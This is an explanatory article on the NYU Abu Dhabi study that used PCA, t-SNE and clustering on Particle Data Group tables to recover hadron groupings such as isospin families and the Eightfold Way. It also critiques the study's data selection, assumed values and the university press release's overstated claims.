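# The NYU Abu Dhabi study "Rediscovering the Standard Model with AI"

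## The study and the particle physics behind it

*Rediscovering the Standard Model with AI* (2025), by Aya Abdelhaq, Pellegrino Piantadosi and Fernando Quevedo, examines whether simple machine-learning methods can find the main patterns of particle physics in tables of measurements. The Standard Model is the theory of the known elementary particles and of the strong, weak and electromagnetic forces. The three physicists, all at New York University Abu Dhabi, gave their programs different combinations of mass, spin, lifetime and decay products, but no theory. They report that the programs recovered groupings that physicists had worked out between the 1930s and the 1970s. The programs separated particles that decay by the strong force from those that decay by the weak force, and baryons (relatives of the proton) from mesons (relatives of the pion). They also grouped the lighter particles into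 the small families of isospin and the larger ones of the Eightfold Way, a classification from 1961. Among excited baryons, the physicists also found Regge trajectories, which are families whose spin rises in a nearly straight line with the square of their mass.

Piantadosi, a postdoctoral associate, presented the work to other physicists before the paper was out. The programme of the String Phenomenology 2025 conference lists a talk by Piantadosi under the same title on 10 July, without an abstract. At the PASCOS conference in Durham on 25 July, Piantadosi (2025), in slides also titled *Rediscovering the Standard Model with AI*, described it as work in progress, though the slides already contain the main results. The 22-page preprint followed on 6 August. In November Piantadosi gave a seminar at the Newton Institute in Cambridge, *Rediscovering the Standard Model of Particle Physics with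 AI* (2025). NYU Abu Dhabi's press release, *New Study Shows AI Recreates Foundations of Particle Physics*, names the Journal of High Energy Physics (JHEP) as the paper's journal but gives no volume, date or DOI. Aletihad's newspaper version of the release, *NYU Abu Dhabi study shows AI can rediscover fundamental physics laws* (2026), is dated 31 March.

### Forces, particles and decays

Gravity is too weak to matter between single particles, which leaves three forces. The electromagnetic force acts on anything with electric charge, and its carrier is the photon. The strong force binds quarks into protons and neutrons, and indirectly binds those into atomic nuclei; its carriers are the gluons. The weak force causes certain radioactive decays, such as that of a free neutron into a proton, an electron and an antineutrino. Its carriers, the W and Z particles, are heavy, and that is why its range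 is so short, as Quevedo and Schachner (2024) explain in *Cambridge Lectures on The Standard Model*. (This is the same Quevedo. The lectures come from a Cambridge course of 2020 to 2023, and they are a useful check on what one of the study's authors means by "Standard Model".)

Particles of matter are broadly divided into leptons and hadrons. The six leptons are the electron, its heavier copies the muon and the tau, and three neutrinos. Hadrons are made of quarks and are held together by the strong force, which does not act on leptons. Baryons are hadrons that contain three quarks, and mesons are hadrons that contain a quark and an antiquark. Because there are hundreds of hadrons, a project that sorts particles by their measured properties deals mostly with them.

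Spin is a particle's built-in angular momentum, and it comes only in whole or half multiples of a fixed unit. Quarks and antiquarks each have spin 1/2, so a baryon, made of three quarks, always has half-integer spin, and a meson, made of a quark and an antiquark, always has whole-number spin. When spin is among the inputs, it is therefore enough to tell any baryon from any meson.

Nearly all hadrons are unstable. An unstable particle turns into lighter ones, and each possible set of products is called a decay mode. A mode's branching ratio is the share of decays that produce that set. For example, the Λ (lambda), a baryon somewhat heavier than the proton, decays into a proton and a negative pion about 64 per cent of the time and into a neutron and a neutral pion in most of the rest. How long a particle lasts depends heavily on which force causes the decay. Strong decays take around 10⁻²³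 seconds, too short for the particle to leave a track, so experimenters see such a hadron only as a peak in the energy of its decay products, called a resonance. Weak decays are slower by many powers of ten.

| Particle | Kind | Quarks | Mass (MeV) | Spin | Mean lifetime (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proton | baryon | uud | 938.27 | 1/2 | stable |
| Neutron | baryon | udd | 939.57 | 1/2 | about 880 |
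| Λ | baryon | uds | 1115.68 | 1/2 | 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Δ⁺⁺ (delta) | baryon | uuu | 1232 | 3/2 | 5.6 × 10⁻²⁴ |
| π⁺ (pion) | meson | u, anti-d | 139.57 | 0 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁸ |
| K⁺ (kaon) | meson | u, anti-s | 493.68 | 0 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| ρ⁺ (rho) | meson | u, anti-d | 775.11 | 1 | 4.4 × 10⁻²⁴ |
| Muon | lepton | none | 105.66 | 1/2 | 2.2 × 10⁻⁶ |

The letters u, d and s stand for the up, down and strange quarks. An MeV is one million electronvolts, a unit of energy that particle physicists also use for mass.

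Conserved quantities limit what a particle can decay into. They are numbers that physicists assign to each particle so that the total is the same before and after a reaction. Two examples are electric charge and baryon number, which is +1 for a baryon, −1 for an antibaryon and 0 for a meson or a lepton. A neutron decays into a proton, an electron and an antineutrino, which conserves both quantities. The neutron has charge 0, and the products' charges of +1, −1 and 0 add up to 0. The neutron and the proton each have baryon number +1, and the other two products have 0. The proton is the lightest baryon, so it can't decay without violating conservation of baryon number, and no one has ever observed one decay.

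### From isospin to quarks

The quark column in the table came last. For three decades physicists sorted hadrons with no idea of what was inside them.

The neutron, which James Chadwick discovered in 1932, is only 0.14 per cent heavier than the proton, and the strong force acts on the two almost identically. In the same year, Werner Heisenberg proposed regarding them as two states of one particle, just as an electron has two spin states. This property is called isospin, and it has the same mathematics as spin, the symmetry group SU(2). A family of particles with isospin I has 2I + 1 members with nearly equal masses and different charges: two for the proton and neutron (I = 1/2), three for the pions (I = 1), and four for the Δ baryons (I = 3/2).

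From 1947 on, cosmic rays and then accelerators produced particles that lived far longer than expected. Collisions between pions and protons produce the Λ at a rate that only the strong force could explain, so it should also decay through the strong force. The Λ and the neutral Δ can both decay to a proton and a negative pion, but the Δ takes 5.6 × 10⁻²⁴ seconds and the Λ takes nearly fifty trillion times longer.

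In 1953 Murray Gell-Mann, and independently Tadao Nakano and Kazuhiko Nishijima, explained this with a new number, strangeness, which the strong and electromagnetic forces conserve and the weak force does not. Ordinary particles have strangeness 0, the Λ has −1, and the neutral kaon that appears alongside it has +1. A pion and a proton can produce the pair through the strong force because the total stays at 0. Once the Λ is on its own, it can decay into ordinary particles only through the weak force, which acts more slowly. Physicists had chosen the strangeness values to fit the observed reactions, without measuring strangeness directly, but the scheme proved useful because it also ruled out reactions that nobody went on to observe.

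By the end of the 1950s, physicists knew of dozens of hadrons, each with a charge, a spin, an isospin and a strangeness. In 1961 Gell-Mann and Yuval Ne'eman independently found a larger pattern. The eight lightest baryons of spin 1/2 form a hexagon with two particles at its centre when plotted with position within their isospin family on one axis and strangeness on the other. The proton and neutron form the top row, the Λ and three Σ (sigma) particles the middle row, and two Ξ (xi) particles the bottom row. The light mesons of spin 0 make the same figure. Each set is a multiplet, a set of particles related by a symmetry, in this case that of the group SU(3). Gell-Mann called the scheme the Eightfold Way. Baryons of spin 3/2 fill a triangle of ten, and Gell-Mann predicted its last member, the Ω⁻ (omega-minus), before experimenters found it in 1964.

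This symmetry is much less exact than isospin. Masses within an isospin family of the octet differ by less than one per cent, but across the octet they rise by about 40 per cent from the proton to the heaviest Ξ. The eight particles therefore do not look alike at first glance, and a program that groups particles by mass would not put them together.

Quarks gave a reason for the shapes. In 1964 Gell-Mann and George Zweig separately proposed that hadrons consist of three kinds of constituent: up, with charge +2/3, and down and strange, each with −1/3. Three quarks of three kinds combine in 27 ways, and SU(3) sorts the 27 into multiplets:

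3 ⊗ 3 ⊗ 3 = 10 ⊕ 8 ⊕ 8 ⊕ 1

The lightest baryons fill the group of ten and one of the groups of eight. A quark and an antiquark form a meson, and they can combine in nine ways, which split into a group of eight and a group of one. Strangeness turned out to be the number of strange quarks, with a minus sign for historical reasons.

Many physicists, including Gell-Mann, at first thought quarks were only a mathematical device, because no one had seen a free one. Quevedo and Schachner give most of the credit for changing this view to experiments that fired electrons deep into protons and to James Bjorken and Richard Feynman's interpretation of the results. Physicists discovered a fourth quark, charm, in 1974 and a fifth, bottom, in 1977.

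### Hadron patterns and the Standard Model proper

Everything in that history up to 1964 concerns which hadrons exist and how they sort. The Standard Model in the strict sense is a different kind of object. It is a quantum field theory, and to specify it a physicist lists the elementary fields (quarks, leptons, the Higgs field) and states the symmetry group of the forces:

SU(3) × SU(2) × U(1)

These are gauge symmetries, meaning that the equations keep their form even when the transformation differs from one point of space and time to the next. This requires a carrier for each independent transformation. SU(3) has eight, which are the gluons, and the rest of the group has four, which end up as the W⁺, the W⁻, the Z and the photon. Physicists can then use the fields and the group to write down the Lagrangian, a single expression that fixes how every field behaves and how the fields interact.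 From it they calculate decay rates and collision probabilities. Some numbers in the Lagrangian, such as the masses and the strengths of the forces, have to come from experiment.

In the Higgs mechanism, a field with a nonzero value in empty space breaks SU(2) × U(1) down to the U(1) of electromagnetism. This gives the W and Z bosons mass and leaves the photon massless. Experimenters at CERN found the field's particle, the Higgs boson, in 2012.

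The same groups appear in the classification of hadrons and in the Standard Model, but they describe different symmetries. The SU(3) of the Eightfold Way is a *flavour* symmetry that mixes up, down and strange quarks, and it is only approximate because the strange quark is heavier than the other two. The SU(3) in the Standard Model's group is exact and acts on *colour*, a threefold charge that every quark carries. Quevedo and Schachner warn their students not to confuse them. Physicists first proposed colour because the three strange quarks in the Ω⁻ would otherwise be in identical states, which the exclusion principle forbids. No hadron has any net colour, so a table of hadrons has no column for it.

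Isospin and the weak force both use SU(2), which is misleading in the same way. The isospin group relates the up quark to the down quark whichever way they spin, while the weak group includes leptons and acts only on left-handed particles (roughly, those whose spin points against their motion). "Hypercharge" also has two meanings. For light hadrons, it is baryon number plus strangeness, and a hadron's electric charge is its position in its isospin family plus half its hypercharge, which gives 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 for the proton. In the Standard Model's group, hypercharge is a different number, equal to −1/2 for the left-handed electron even though the electron's baryon number and strangeness are both zero.

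The theory explains the patterns. The strong force acts in the same way on every flavour of quark, and the up and down quarks are both very light compared with a hadron, so swapping one for the other changes little. This symmetry is called isospin. Swapping in the heavier strange quark changes more, which gives the rougher symmetry of the Eightfold Way. Baryon number is what Quevedo and Schachner call an accidental symmetry. It holds without being built in, because the terms that the gauge group allows in the Lagrangian happen to respect it.

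Working back from the patterns to the theory is much harder. The Eightfold Way dates from 1961 and the modern theory of the strong force from 1973. In between, physicists proposed quarks and colour, carried out the electron-scattering experiments and calculated that the strong force weakens at short distances. A program that finds the octet of baryons has got at best as far as physicists had in 1961. It still lacks the symmetry group, which Gell-Mann and Ne'eman had identified along with the particle groupings.

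Abdelhaq, Piantadosi and Quevedo say in the body of their paper that their programs neither start with the symmetries nor derive them. The programs return clusters of particles, which the physicists then match with multiplets they already know. They leave it to future work to train a model that could connect a cluster with a symmetry group by itself. They describe their approach, which is much narrower than the paper's title, as "essentially only kinematical", meaning that it deals with the properties of particles and leaves out the dynamics, the rules by which particles interact.

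### What "AI" means in the study

The methods are all forms of unsupervised learning, in which a program looks for structure in data without being given the answers. A supervised program would instead learn from examples already labelled as baryons or mesons, then label new cases. Each particle is a row of numbers in a table, treated as a point in a space with one dimension per column. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which the points spread out most, t-SNE draws a flat map on which near neighbours stay near, and clustering divides the points into groups. The resulting pictures and lists of groups have no names attached, so a person has to recognise that a particular group is, for example, the baryon octet.

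None of this involves a neural network or a language model. Karl Pearson described PCA in 1901, and Laurens van der Maaten and Geoffrey Hinton published t-SNE in 2008. Their simplicity is an advantage in a test of rediscovery. The Eightfold Way appears many times in a large language model's training text, so it would be hard to show that the model had found the pattern afresh. PCA has no training text. Knowledge of the answer can still get in, but only through the people who choose the particles, the columns and, for some methods, the number of groups.

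In the paper's abstract, Abdelhaq and colleagues ask whether AI can "autonomously recover known structures of the Standard Model" from experimental data, without theoretical input. They conclude that machine learning can reproduce key aspects of it, which is already a bold claim. NYU Abu Dhabi omits the important qualifier "known" in its own account. The university says the team showed that AI "can independently rediscover fundamental principles of particle physics", and that an "AI system" identified the organising principles behind dozens of particles. The team ran several separate analyses rather than using a single system, and the physicists chose the particles and inputs for each.

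The release lists baryon number, isospin and charm as "fundamental symmetries". According to Quevedo's own lectures, baryon number is an accidental symmetry, isospin is approximate, and charm counts one type of quark. Right after mentioning the discovery of quarks, the release says that AI "can reach similar conclusions using data alone", but the paper lists the recovery of quarks as future work. The physicists had already become more careful on this point over the summer of 2025. In the July slides, Piantadosi included the existence of strange, charm and bottom quarks among the conclusions, while the August preprint reports only "indications" of the corresponding quantum numbers.

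NYU Abu Dhabi states in its release that the team used data "from particle discoveries of the 1950s and 1960s". This cannot be right as it stands, because the release also lists charm among the features that the AI found, and no one had observed charm before 1974. The study restricts some of its analyses to particles that its authors treat as known in the early years, but others include charmed and bottom hadrons. The measurements come from the current tables of the Particle Data Group, the collaboration that compiles the field's standard values.

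## The data the study used

The study used the Particle Data Group's 2024 review, which physicists cite by its first author as Navas (2024). Its *Summary Tables* give 15 January 2024 as the cut-off date for new results. The particles' values are therefore about sixty years newer than the Eightfold Way, whatever period the particles themselves belong to.

Abdelhaq and colleagues arranged these values as a short list of each particle's mass, spin and lifetime, and as a table of decay products with a row for each particle and a column for each possible product. To sort baryons from mesons, they recorded only whether a product appears in the particle's chain of decays. For the excited baryons, they weighted the decay modes by their branching ratios.

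The isospin and Eightfold Way results rest on the short lists. For the Eightfold Way, the paper has a table of 36 hadrons, including these:

| Particle | Mass (MeV) | Spin | Lifetime (s) | Charge | Baryon number | Isospin | Multiplet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π⁰ | 134.98 | 0 | 8.4 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 0 | 0 | 1 | spin-0 meson nonet |
| p | 938.27 | 1/2 | stable | +1 | 1 | 1/2 | baryon octet |
| Σ⁰ | 1192.64 | 1/2 | 7.4 × 10⁻²⁰ | 0 | 1 | 1 | baryon octet |
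| Σ⁺ | 1189.37 | 1/2 | 8.0 × 10⁻¹¹ | +1 | 1 | 1 | baryon octet |
| φ | 1019.46 | 1 | 1.5 × 10⁻²² | 0 | 0 | 0 | spin-1 meson nonet |
| Δ⁺⁺ | 1232 | 3/2 | 5.6 × 10⁻²⁴ | +2 | 1 | 3/2 | baryon decuplet |
| Δ⁻ | 1232 | 3/2 | 5.6 × 10⁻²⁴ | −1 | 1 | 3/2 | baryon decuplet |
| Σ*⁺ | 1382.8 | 3/2 | 4.48 × 10⁻²³ | +1 | 1 | 1 | baryon decuplet |
| Ξ*⁰ | 1531.8 | 3/2 | 2.3 × 10⁻²³ | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | baryon decuplet |
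| Ω⁻ | 1672.45 | 3/2 | 8.2 × 10⁻¹¹ | −1 | 1 | 0 | baryon decuplet |

(A nonet is a group of eight plus a group of one. An asterisk marks a heavier, short-lived relative of the particle with the same letter.)

The physicists gave the clustering program only the mass, spin and lifetime columns. The isospin, multiplet, charge and baryon number columns are there for people who want to check the clusters.

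Piantadosi described the inputs in November 2025 as "only experimental data and no theoretical input". There is a good case for that description, because an experimenter can measure a hadron's mass, lifetime, spin and decay products without any idea of what it is made of. The inputs did not include quark content, and "Rediscovering the Standard Model with AI" explains in footnotes that it mentions quarks only for convenience. Gell-Mann had more information in 1961, because the hadrons he worked with had already been assigned isospin and strangeness.

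Theory can also enter the data through the choice of rows, the way the Particle Data Group arrives at its values, and any numbers the physicists had to make up. The claim is weaker on all three points.

### Which particles, and from when

Abdelhaq and colleagues restricted the paper's Eightfold Way analysis to particles "known before 1960". They also used the label "pre-1960" on the July slides, but the particles' discovery dates do not fit that cutoff.

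| Hadrons in the paper's table | How many | First observed |
|---|---|---|
| Proton, neutron | 2 | 1919, 1932 |
| Pions | 3 | 1947 (charged), 1950 (neutral) |
| Kaons | 4 | from 1947; the long-lived neutral one in 1956 |
| Λ, Σ, Ξ | 6 | 1950 to 1959 |
| Δ | 4 | 1952 |
| Σ* | 3 | 1960 |
| η, ρ, ω, K* | 9 | 1961 |
| φ, Ξ* | 3 | 1962 |
| η′, Ω⁻ | 2 | 1964 |

Seventeen of the 36 hadrons date from 1960 or later. Particle Data Group's *Σ BARYONS* credits the Σ* to a 1960 paper, and the Ω⁻ followed in 1964. The same analysis includes leptons, among them the tau, first observed in the mid-1970s. For the hadrons, NYU Abu Dhabi's phrase about discoveries of the 1950s and 1960s is more accurate than the paper's wording, though the proton, the neutron and several mesons are older.

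The error affects some results more than others. The particles actually known at the end of 1959 included all eight baryons of the octet, because the Ξ⁰ had just been discovered, but only seven of the nine spin-0 mesons, four of the ten members of the decuplet and no spin-1 mesons. All of the spin-1 nonet and most of the decuplet therefore depend on later discoveries, while the baryon octet does not. The study's list already includes the Ω⁻, the missing particle that made the Eightfold Way famous.

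A bigger problem is that the table omits hadrons that were already known. Its 36 hadrons are exactly the members of four complete multiplets (9 + 8 + 9 + 10). By the end of 1962, experimenters had also found the Λ(1405) and the Λ(1520), two heavier relatives of the Λ, and a spin-2 meson now called f₂(1270), none of which belongs to these multiplets. Someone who had never heard of the Eightfold Way would have had no reason to include the Ω⁻ and omit the Λ(1405). The physicists did add the leptons as outsiders, which is a partial check, but they added no hadrons that would break the pattern. This selection is a theoretical input, and probably the most important one in the Eightfold Way analysis.

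### Theory inside the measurements

The four Δ baryons are identical in every column that the program used. Navas (2024), in *∆ BARYONS*, gives a single mass of about 1232 MeV and a single width of about 117 MeV, both labelled "mixed charges". (The width is the energy spread of the resonance peak, from which physicists calculate the lifetime.) Identical rows are points in the same place, so any sensible clustering method will group them. Abdelhaq and colleagues count the Δ group among the isospin families their analysis recovered, but the Particle Data Group had already merged the four because they are an isospin family.

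The merging comes from how physicists extract the numbers. The width in the Particle Data Group's *∆(1232) BREIT-WIGNER WIDTHS* is an estimate based on several partial-wave analyses. In such an analysis, physicists fit data on pions scattering off protons with a sum of terms, one for each combination of angular momentum and isospin, and look for a resonance in each term. The result also depends on how they define the particle. If they use a pole in the scattering amplitude instead of a standard peak formula, the Δ has a mass of 1210 MeV and a width of 100 MeV. All four charges share the same values under both definitions.

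Other isospin families are not as easy to group from the data, and the lifetime column makes some of them harder to group. The Σ⁺ lives about a billion times longer than the Σ⁰, because the Σ⁰ can decay to a Λ and a photon through the electromagnetic force. The charged pions live about 300 million times longer than the neutral one for a similar reason. The three Σ* baryons have separately measured masses, from 1382.8 to 1387.2 MeV. These are also modern values, as the Particle Data Group omits the early measurements, which combined the charges. A program that groups the proton with the neutron, or the three Σ* together, has therefore found a real similarity in the data, but grouping the Δ baryons is not evidence that it has done so.

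Some of the lifetimes in the paper's table also look wrong. A resonance's lifetime is the reduced Planck constant divided by its width. The Particle Data Group lists widths of 36 to 39 MeV for the Σ*, which give a lifetime of about 1.8 × 10⁻²³ seconds, but the table has about 4.4 × 10⁻²³. For the Ξ*, the latest edition of the group's review, Takahashi (2026), lists widths of 9.1 and 9.9 MeV, which give about 7 × 10⁻²³ seconds, but the table has about 2.2 × 10⁻²³. With the correct figures, the lifetime rises from Δ to Σ* to Ξ*, whereas the paper's table reverses the order of the last two. The errors are a factor of two or three, and the column spans 26 powers of ten even without the proton, so they should not disturb the large clusters. They could shift the finer divisions if the program used the same values.

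Spin is harder to measure than mass, and physicists assigned some hadrons a spin from theory long before they could test it. The Particle Data Group's *Ω BARYONS* notes that the quantum numbers of the Ω⁻ "follow from the assignment of the particle to the baryon decuplet". Two experiments ruled out spin 1/2 in 1978 and found their data consistent with 3/2. A 2006 experiment found 3/2, on the assumption that two charmed baryons have spin 1/2. A 2021 experiment determined the spin from the complete decay chain of Ω⁻ pairs. *Ω BARYONS* (Navas, 2024) still describes spin 3/2 with positive parity as the quark-model prediction, but calls the spin itself "fairly well established".

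The 3/2 in the table is now a measured value, but in 1964 it was a consequence of the Eightfold Way. This makes it difficult to defend the study as both free of theory and a replay of history, because using modern tables helps with the first claim but undermines the second.

Experiments have not yet established every spin. Particle Data Group's *Ξ(1530) 3/2+* (2025) calls the evidence for the spin of the Ξ* conclusive, but only if a charmed baryon, the Λc⁺, has the spin and parity that physicists expect. Another charmed baryon, the Ξc⁺, has a listed spin of 1/2, but Takahashi (2026), in *Ξc+*, states that no one has measured its spin or parity. The paper's extension to charm maps light and heavy hadrons by their physical properties. If those properties include spin, as in the other maps, a value like the Ξc⁺ spin comes from the quark model.

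The data on excited baryons depend even more on analysis. Six determinations of the Δ(1950)'s width, in Particle Data Group's *∆(1950) BREIT-WIGNER WIDTH*, range from 224 to 340 MeV. Branching ratios can be still less certain. According to *∆ BARYONS* (Takahashi, 2026), the Δ(1700) decays to a Δ(1232) and a pion between 9 and 70 per cent of the time. Anyone who weights decay modes by branching ratio has to pick a number from that range. Abdelhaq and colleagues sensibly limited this part of the study to baryons with well-measured masses and spins and observed decays, but this does not narrow the ranges for the branching ratios.

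The decay lists also have isospin built in. They give the main decay of the Δ(1232) as "Nπ", where N stands for either a proton or a neutron, so whoever compiled the list had already treated the two as one kind of particle.

### A lifetime for the proton

No one has seen a proton decay, so its lifetime has never been measured. Abdelhaq and colleagues mention in a footnote that they assigned the proton an arbitrary large lifetime, of the order of 10⁵⁰ seconds. The strongest experimental lower limits, which apply to particular decay modes, are a little under 10⁴² seconds. How much the assigned value matters depends on a technical choice.

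Clustering and t-SNE both work with distances between particles. Mass in MeV and lifetime in seconds have no common scale, so the usual first step is to standardise each column: subtract the column's mean from every value and divide by its standard deviation. Suppose that one value in a column of *n* is enormous and the rest are negligible beside it. The standardised values are then

proton: √(*n* − 1)  every other particle: −1/√(*n* − 1)

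Standardising the lifetimes of the 36 hadrons in the table would give the proton a value of 5.9 and every other hadron −0.17. The neutron lives for minutes and the Δ for less than 10⁻²³ seconds, but their standardised lifetimes would differ by less than 10⁻⁴⁶. The column would only distinguish the proton from the other hadrons, and all the information about strong and weak decays would be lost.

Taking logarithms first avoids this and preserves the differences between forces. The logarithms of the lifetimes run from about −23 to 3, except for the proton's, which is 50. The proton still distorts the scale. Using the table's own values, the standard deviation of the logarithms is about 13 with the proton and 7 without it. The lifetime column is there to provide contrasts like the one between the Δ, which decays by the strong force, and the Λ, which decays by the weak force. The gap between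 them is 1.9 standard deviations without the proton, but only 1.0 with the proton included at its invented value of 10⁵⁰. That value also puts the proton 3.6 standard deviations from the neutron, while the whole range of spins, from 0 to 3/2, covers 2.6.

The physicists don't specify in the footnote or the map captions whether they took logarithms, and the preprint's online record lists no code or data that would settle it. Logarithms are more likely, since the physicists plotted mass against lifetime on logarithmic axes elsewhere in the study. The maps don't settle the question, because although the proton and neutron appear together, that could happen with or without logarithms. t-SNE preserves which points are nearest to each other much better than how far apart they are.

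The footnote covers only the proton, but the leptons raise the same difficulty. The electron is stable too, and experiments have set only upper limits on neutrino masses, so those entries also need values that no one has measured.

### What the inputs leave out

Electric charge is the most surprising omission from the short lists. It is about the easiest property to measure, since a charged particle's track curves one way or the other in a magnetic field, and using it would not have compromised the claim of working without theory. Omitting it makes the test harder, which is to the study's credit, but also limits what the program could find. Charge distinguishes the members of an isospin family and fixes their order along one axis of the octet's hexagon. From mass, spin and lifetime, a program can at best find that certain particles belong together, not how they are arranged.

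The present-or-absent decay table also leaves out searches that found nothing, which provide much of the evidence for conservation laws. For example, experimenters have searched for the decay of the Ω⁻ into a Λ and a pion, which would change strangeness by two units, and Navas gives an upper limit of about three in a million. Because the table records only observed products, this decay is left blank, just like a decay that no one has looked for.

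The most important omission from the study's data is how particles are produced. The data include the slow decay of the Λ, which is unremarkable on its own, but not how readily collisions produce it. A long lifetime is neither necessary nor sufficient for strangeness. The charged pion lives a hundred times longer than the Λ and has no strangeness. The K* has strangeness but decays in about 10⁻²³ seconds, because it can turn into a kaon and a pion without changing the total strangeness.

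Information about how particles are produced entered the study through the physicists' choice of particles. For their isospin map, they kept only the leptons and the lightest hadrons made of up and down quarks. They justified this by saying they were excluding particles that the strong force produces but that live unexpectedly long. This is the original argument for strangeness, from the 1950s, and they applied it by hand before the program ran. It doesn't fully justify the selection, because the K* decays as fast as any ordinary resonance, so this rule wouldn't exclude it. Excluding the K* requires already knowing that the kaon among its decay products is strange.

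## What lifetimes reveal about the forces

Abdelhaq and colleagues obtained the paper's first result without machine learning, by plotting mass against lifetime for the known particles on logarithmic axes. They describe two groups. The first, with lifetimes of around 10⁻²² seconds, is mostly hadrons that decay through the strong force. The second is more spread out, from about 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁶ seconds, and its members decay through the weak force. The neutral pion, the η and the Σ⁰, which decay mainly through the electromagnetic force, lie between the groups on a second plot that shows only light hadrons.

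The lifetimes in the paper's table of 36 hadrons fit this description well. Eighteen of the hadrons live between 4 × 10⁻²⁴ and 1.5 × 10⁻²² seconds, and all of them decay through the strong force. Twelve live between 8 × 10⁻¹¹ and 5 × 10⁻⁸ seconds, and all of them decay through the weak force. The other six are the η′, which lives 3.2 × 10⁻²¹ seconds, the three that decay through the electromagnetic force, and the neutron and proton, which outlive all the others.

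In their conclusions, the physicists credit this result to "simple clustering algorithms", although they describe no clustering at this stage. A program could probably have found the weak group. With the proton and neutron set aside, the widest gap in the table is nearly six powers of ten, between the neutral pion and the Σ⁺, and the Σ⁺ and all the longer-lived particles decay weakly. No such gap separates strong decays from electromagnetic ones. The next widest gap is between the η and the neutral pion, so a program that cut the list at its two widest gaps would put the neutral pion in its own group and leave the η and the Σ⁰ with the Δ.

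The same pattern appears with more particles. Harshman's *Visualizing the Mass and Width Spectrum of Unstable Particles* plotted 139 of them from the 2002 tables as an aid for students. The weak decays stood apart, but Harshman found "no clear gap" between the electromagnetic and the strong ones. Strassler's *Celebrating the Standard Model* (2022) used a similar plot to introduce the forces to general readers. Physicists therefore knew of this pattern well before the study.

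### Width and lifetime

The lifetimes on such a plot come from different kinds of measurement. Light travels 7.8 centimetres in the mean lifetime of a Λ, so experimenters can see how far the particle flies and work out how long it lasted. In the lifetime of a Δ, light travels only 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁵ metres, about the diameter of a proton. Experimenters measure the width of the Δ's resonance peak instead, and convert it with the formula

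τ = ħ / Γ

where τ is the mean lifetime, Γ is the width and ħ is the reduced Planck constant, 6.58 × 10⁻²² MeV seconds. The Δ has a width of about 117 MeV, which gives

τ = (6.58 × 10⁻²²) / 117 ≈ 5.6 × 10⁻²⁴ seconds

The same formula gives the Λ, with its lifetime of 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ seconds, a width of 2.5 × 10⁻¹² MeV, which is far too narrow for an experiment to resolve.

Neither method works well for particles with intermediate lifetimes, which Harshman calls "platypus" states. One way to find the neutral pion's lifetime is to fire photons at heavy nuclei and count the pions produced. Theory relates that count to the width for the reverse process, in which a pion decays into two photons. Dividing that width by the decay's branching ratio gives the total width, and hence the lifetime.

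Harshman also reports knowing of no experiment that had verified τ = ħ/Γ for subatomic particles. The formula is standard theory, and there is no particular reason to doubt it. But physicists use it to calculate the lifetimes at the short end of the axis, and directly measure only those at the long end.

### Why the force affects the lifetime

In quantum theory, each possible decay has an amplitude. In the simplest case, the amplitude is proportional to the coupling *g*, which measures how strongly the force acts on the particles involved. The decay rate is proportional to the square of the amplitude, and the lifetime is the inverse of the rate, so a stronger force means a shorter lifetime. Strassler works this through for the W particle, whose lifetime is proportional to 1/*g*².

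The coupling can't be the whole explanation, because the weak force's coupling is actually somewhat larger than that of electromagnetism. Weak decays are slow mainly because the W is so heavy, at about 80,400 MeV. A Λ doesn't have enough energy to produce a real W, so its decay has to go through a "virtual" one, a disturbance of the W field that never becomes a free particle. For particles much lighter than the W, the rate is roughly

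rate ∝ *g*⁴ *E*⁵ / *M*⁴

where *E* is the energy that the decay releases and *M* is the mass of the W. For the muon, the factor (*E*/*M*)⁴ is about 3 × 10⁻¹².

The fifth power makes weak lifetimes very sensitive to energy. The tau is 17 times heavier than the muon, so by this formula it should decay over a million times faster. It decays about 7.6 million times faster, in 2.9 × 10⁻¹³ seconds, because it also has more ways to decay. *Bottom Baryons* (Takahashi, 2026) gives the Λb, a relative of the Λ that contains a bottom quark, a lifetime of 1.465 × 10⁻¹² seconds, about 180 times shorter than the Λ's. The weak group therefore forms a slanting band on the plot, with heavier particles at shorter lifetimes. The tau falls slightly outside the range that Abdelhaq and colleagues give for the group.

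Energy also explains the three particles in the middle. The Σ⁰ is only 77 MeV heavier than the Λ, and the lightest hadron, the neutral pion, weighs 135 MeV. The Σ⁰ therefore can't decay into a Λ and a pion through the strong force, and it emits a photon instead. Its heavier relative, the neutral Σ*, is 268 MeV above the Λ, which is enough to produce a pion, and its lifetime is thousands of times shorter. The neutral pion has no lighter hadron to decay into, so it decays into two photons.

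### Where the rule breaks

The particles below show how misleading a lifetime can be. The values are rounded from Particle Data Group figures. Where necessary, the width was calculated from the lifetime, or the lifetime from the width.

| Particle | Mass (MeV) | Decays mainly through | Width (MeV) | Lifetime (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z | 91,188 | weak force | 2,496 | 2.6 × 10⁻²⁵ |
| W | 80,363 | weak force | 2,140 | 3.1 × 10⁻²⁵ |
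| Top quark | 172,600 | weak force | 1,420 | 4.6 × 10⁻²⁵ |
| Δ | 1,232 | strong force | 117 | 5.6 × 10⁻²⁴ |
| ηc | 2,984 | strong force | 30 | 2.2 × 10⁻²³ |
| Higgs boson | 125,130 | Higgs couplings | 3.0 | 2.2 × 10⁻²² |
| J/ψ | 3,097 | strong force | 0.093 | 7.1 × 10⁻²¹ |
| Σ⁰ | 1,193 | electromagnetic force | 0.0089 | 7.4 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| Λ | 1,116 | weak force | 2.5 × 10⁻¹² | 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Neutron | 940 | weak force | 7.5 × 10⁻²⁵ | 878 |

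The neutron is the easiest to explain. Takahashi (2026), in *N Baryons*, gives it a lifetime of 878.3 seconds and a mass only 1.293 MeV above the proton's. That difference is all the energy available to make the electron and the antineutrino. Scaling up from the muon's lifetime with the fifth-power rule gives about 8,000 seconds for the neutron. This is nine times too long, but that is fair for a crude estimate that starts from a lifetime of two millionths of a second. Strassler plots the neutron at the energy it releases instead of at its mass, which puts it close to the line of the other weak decays.

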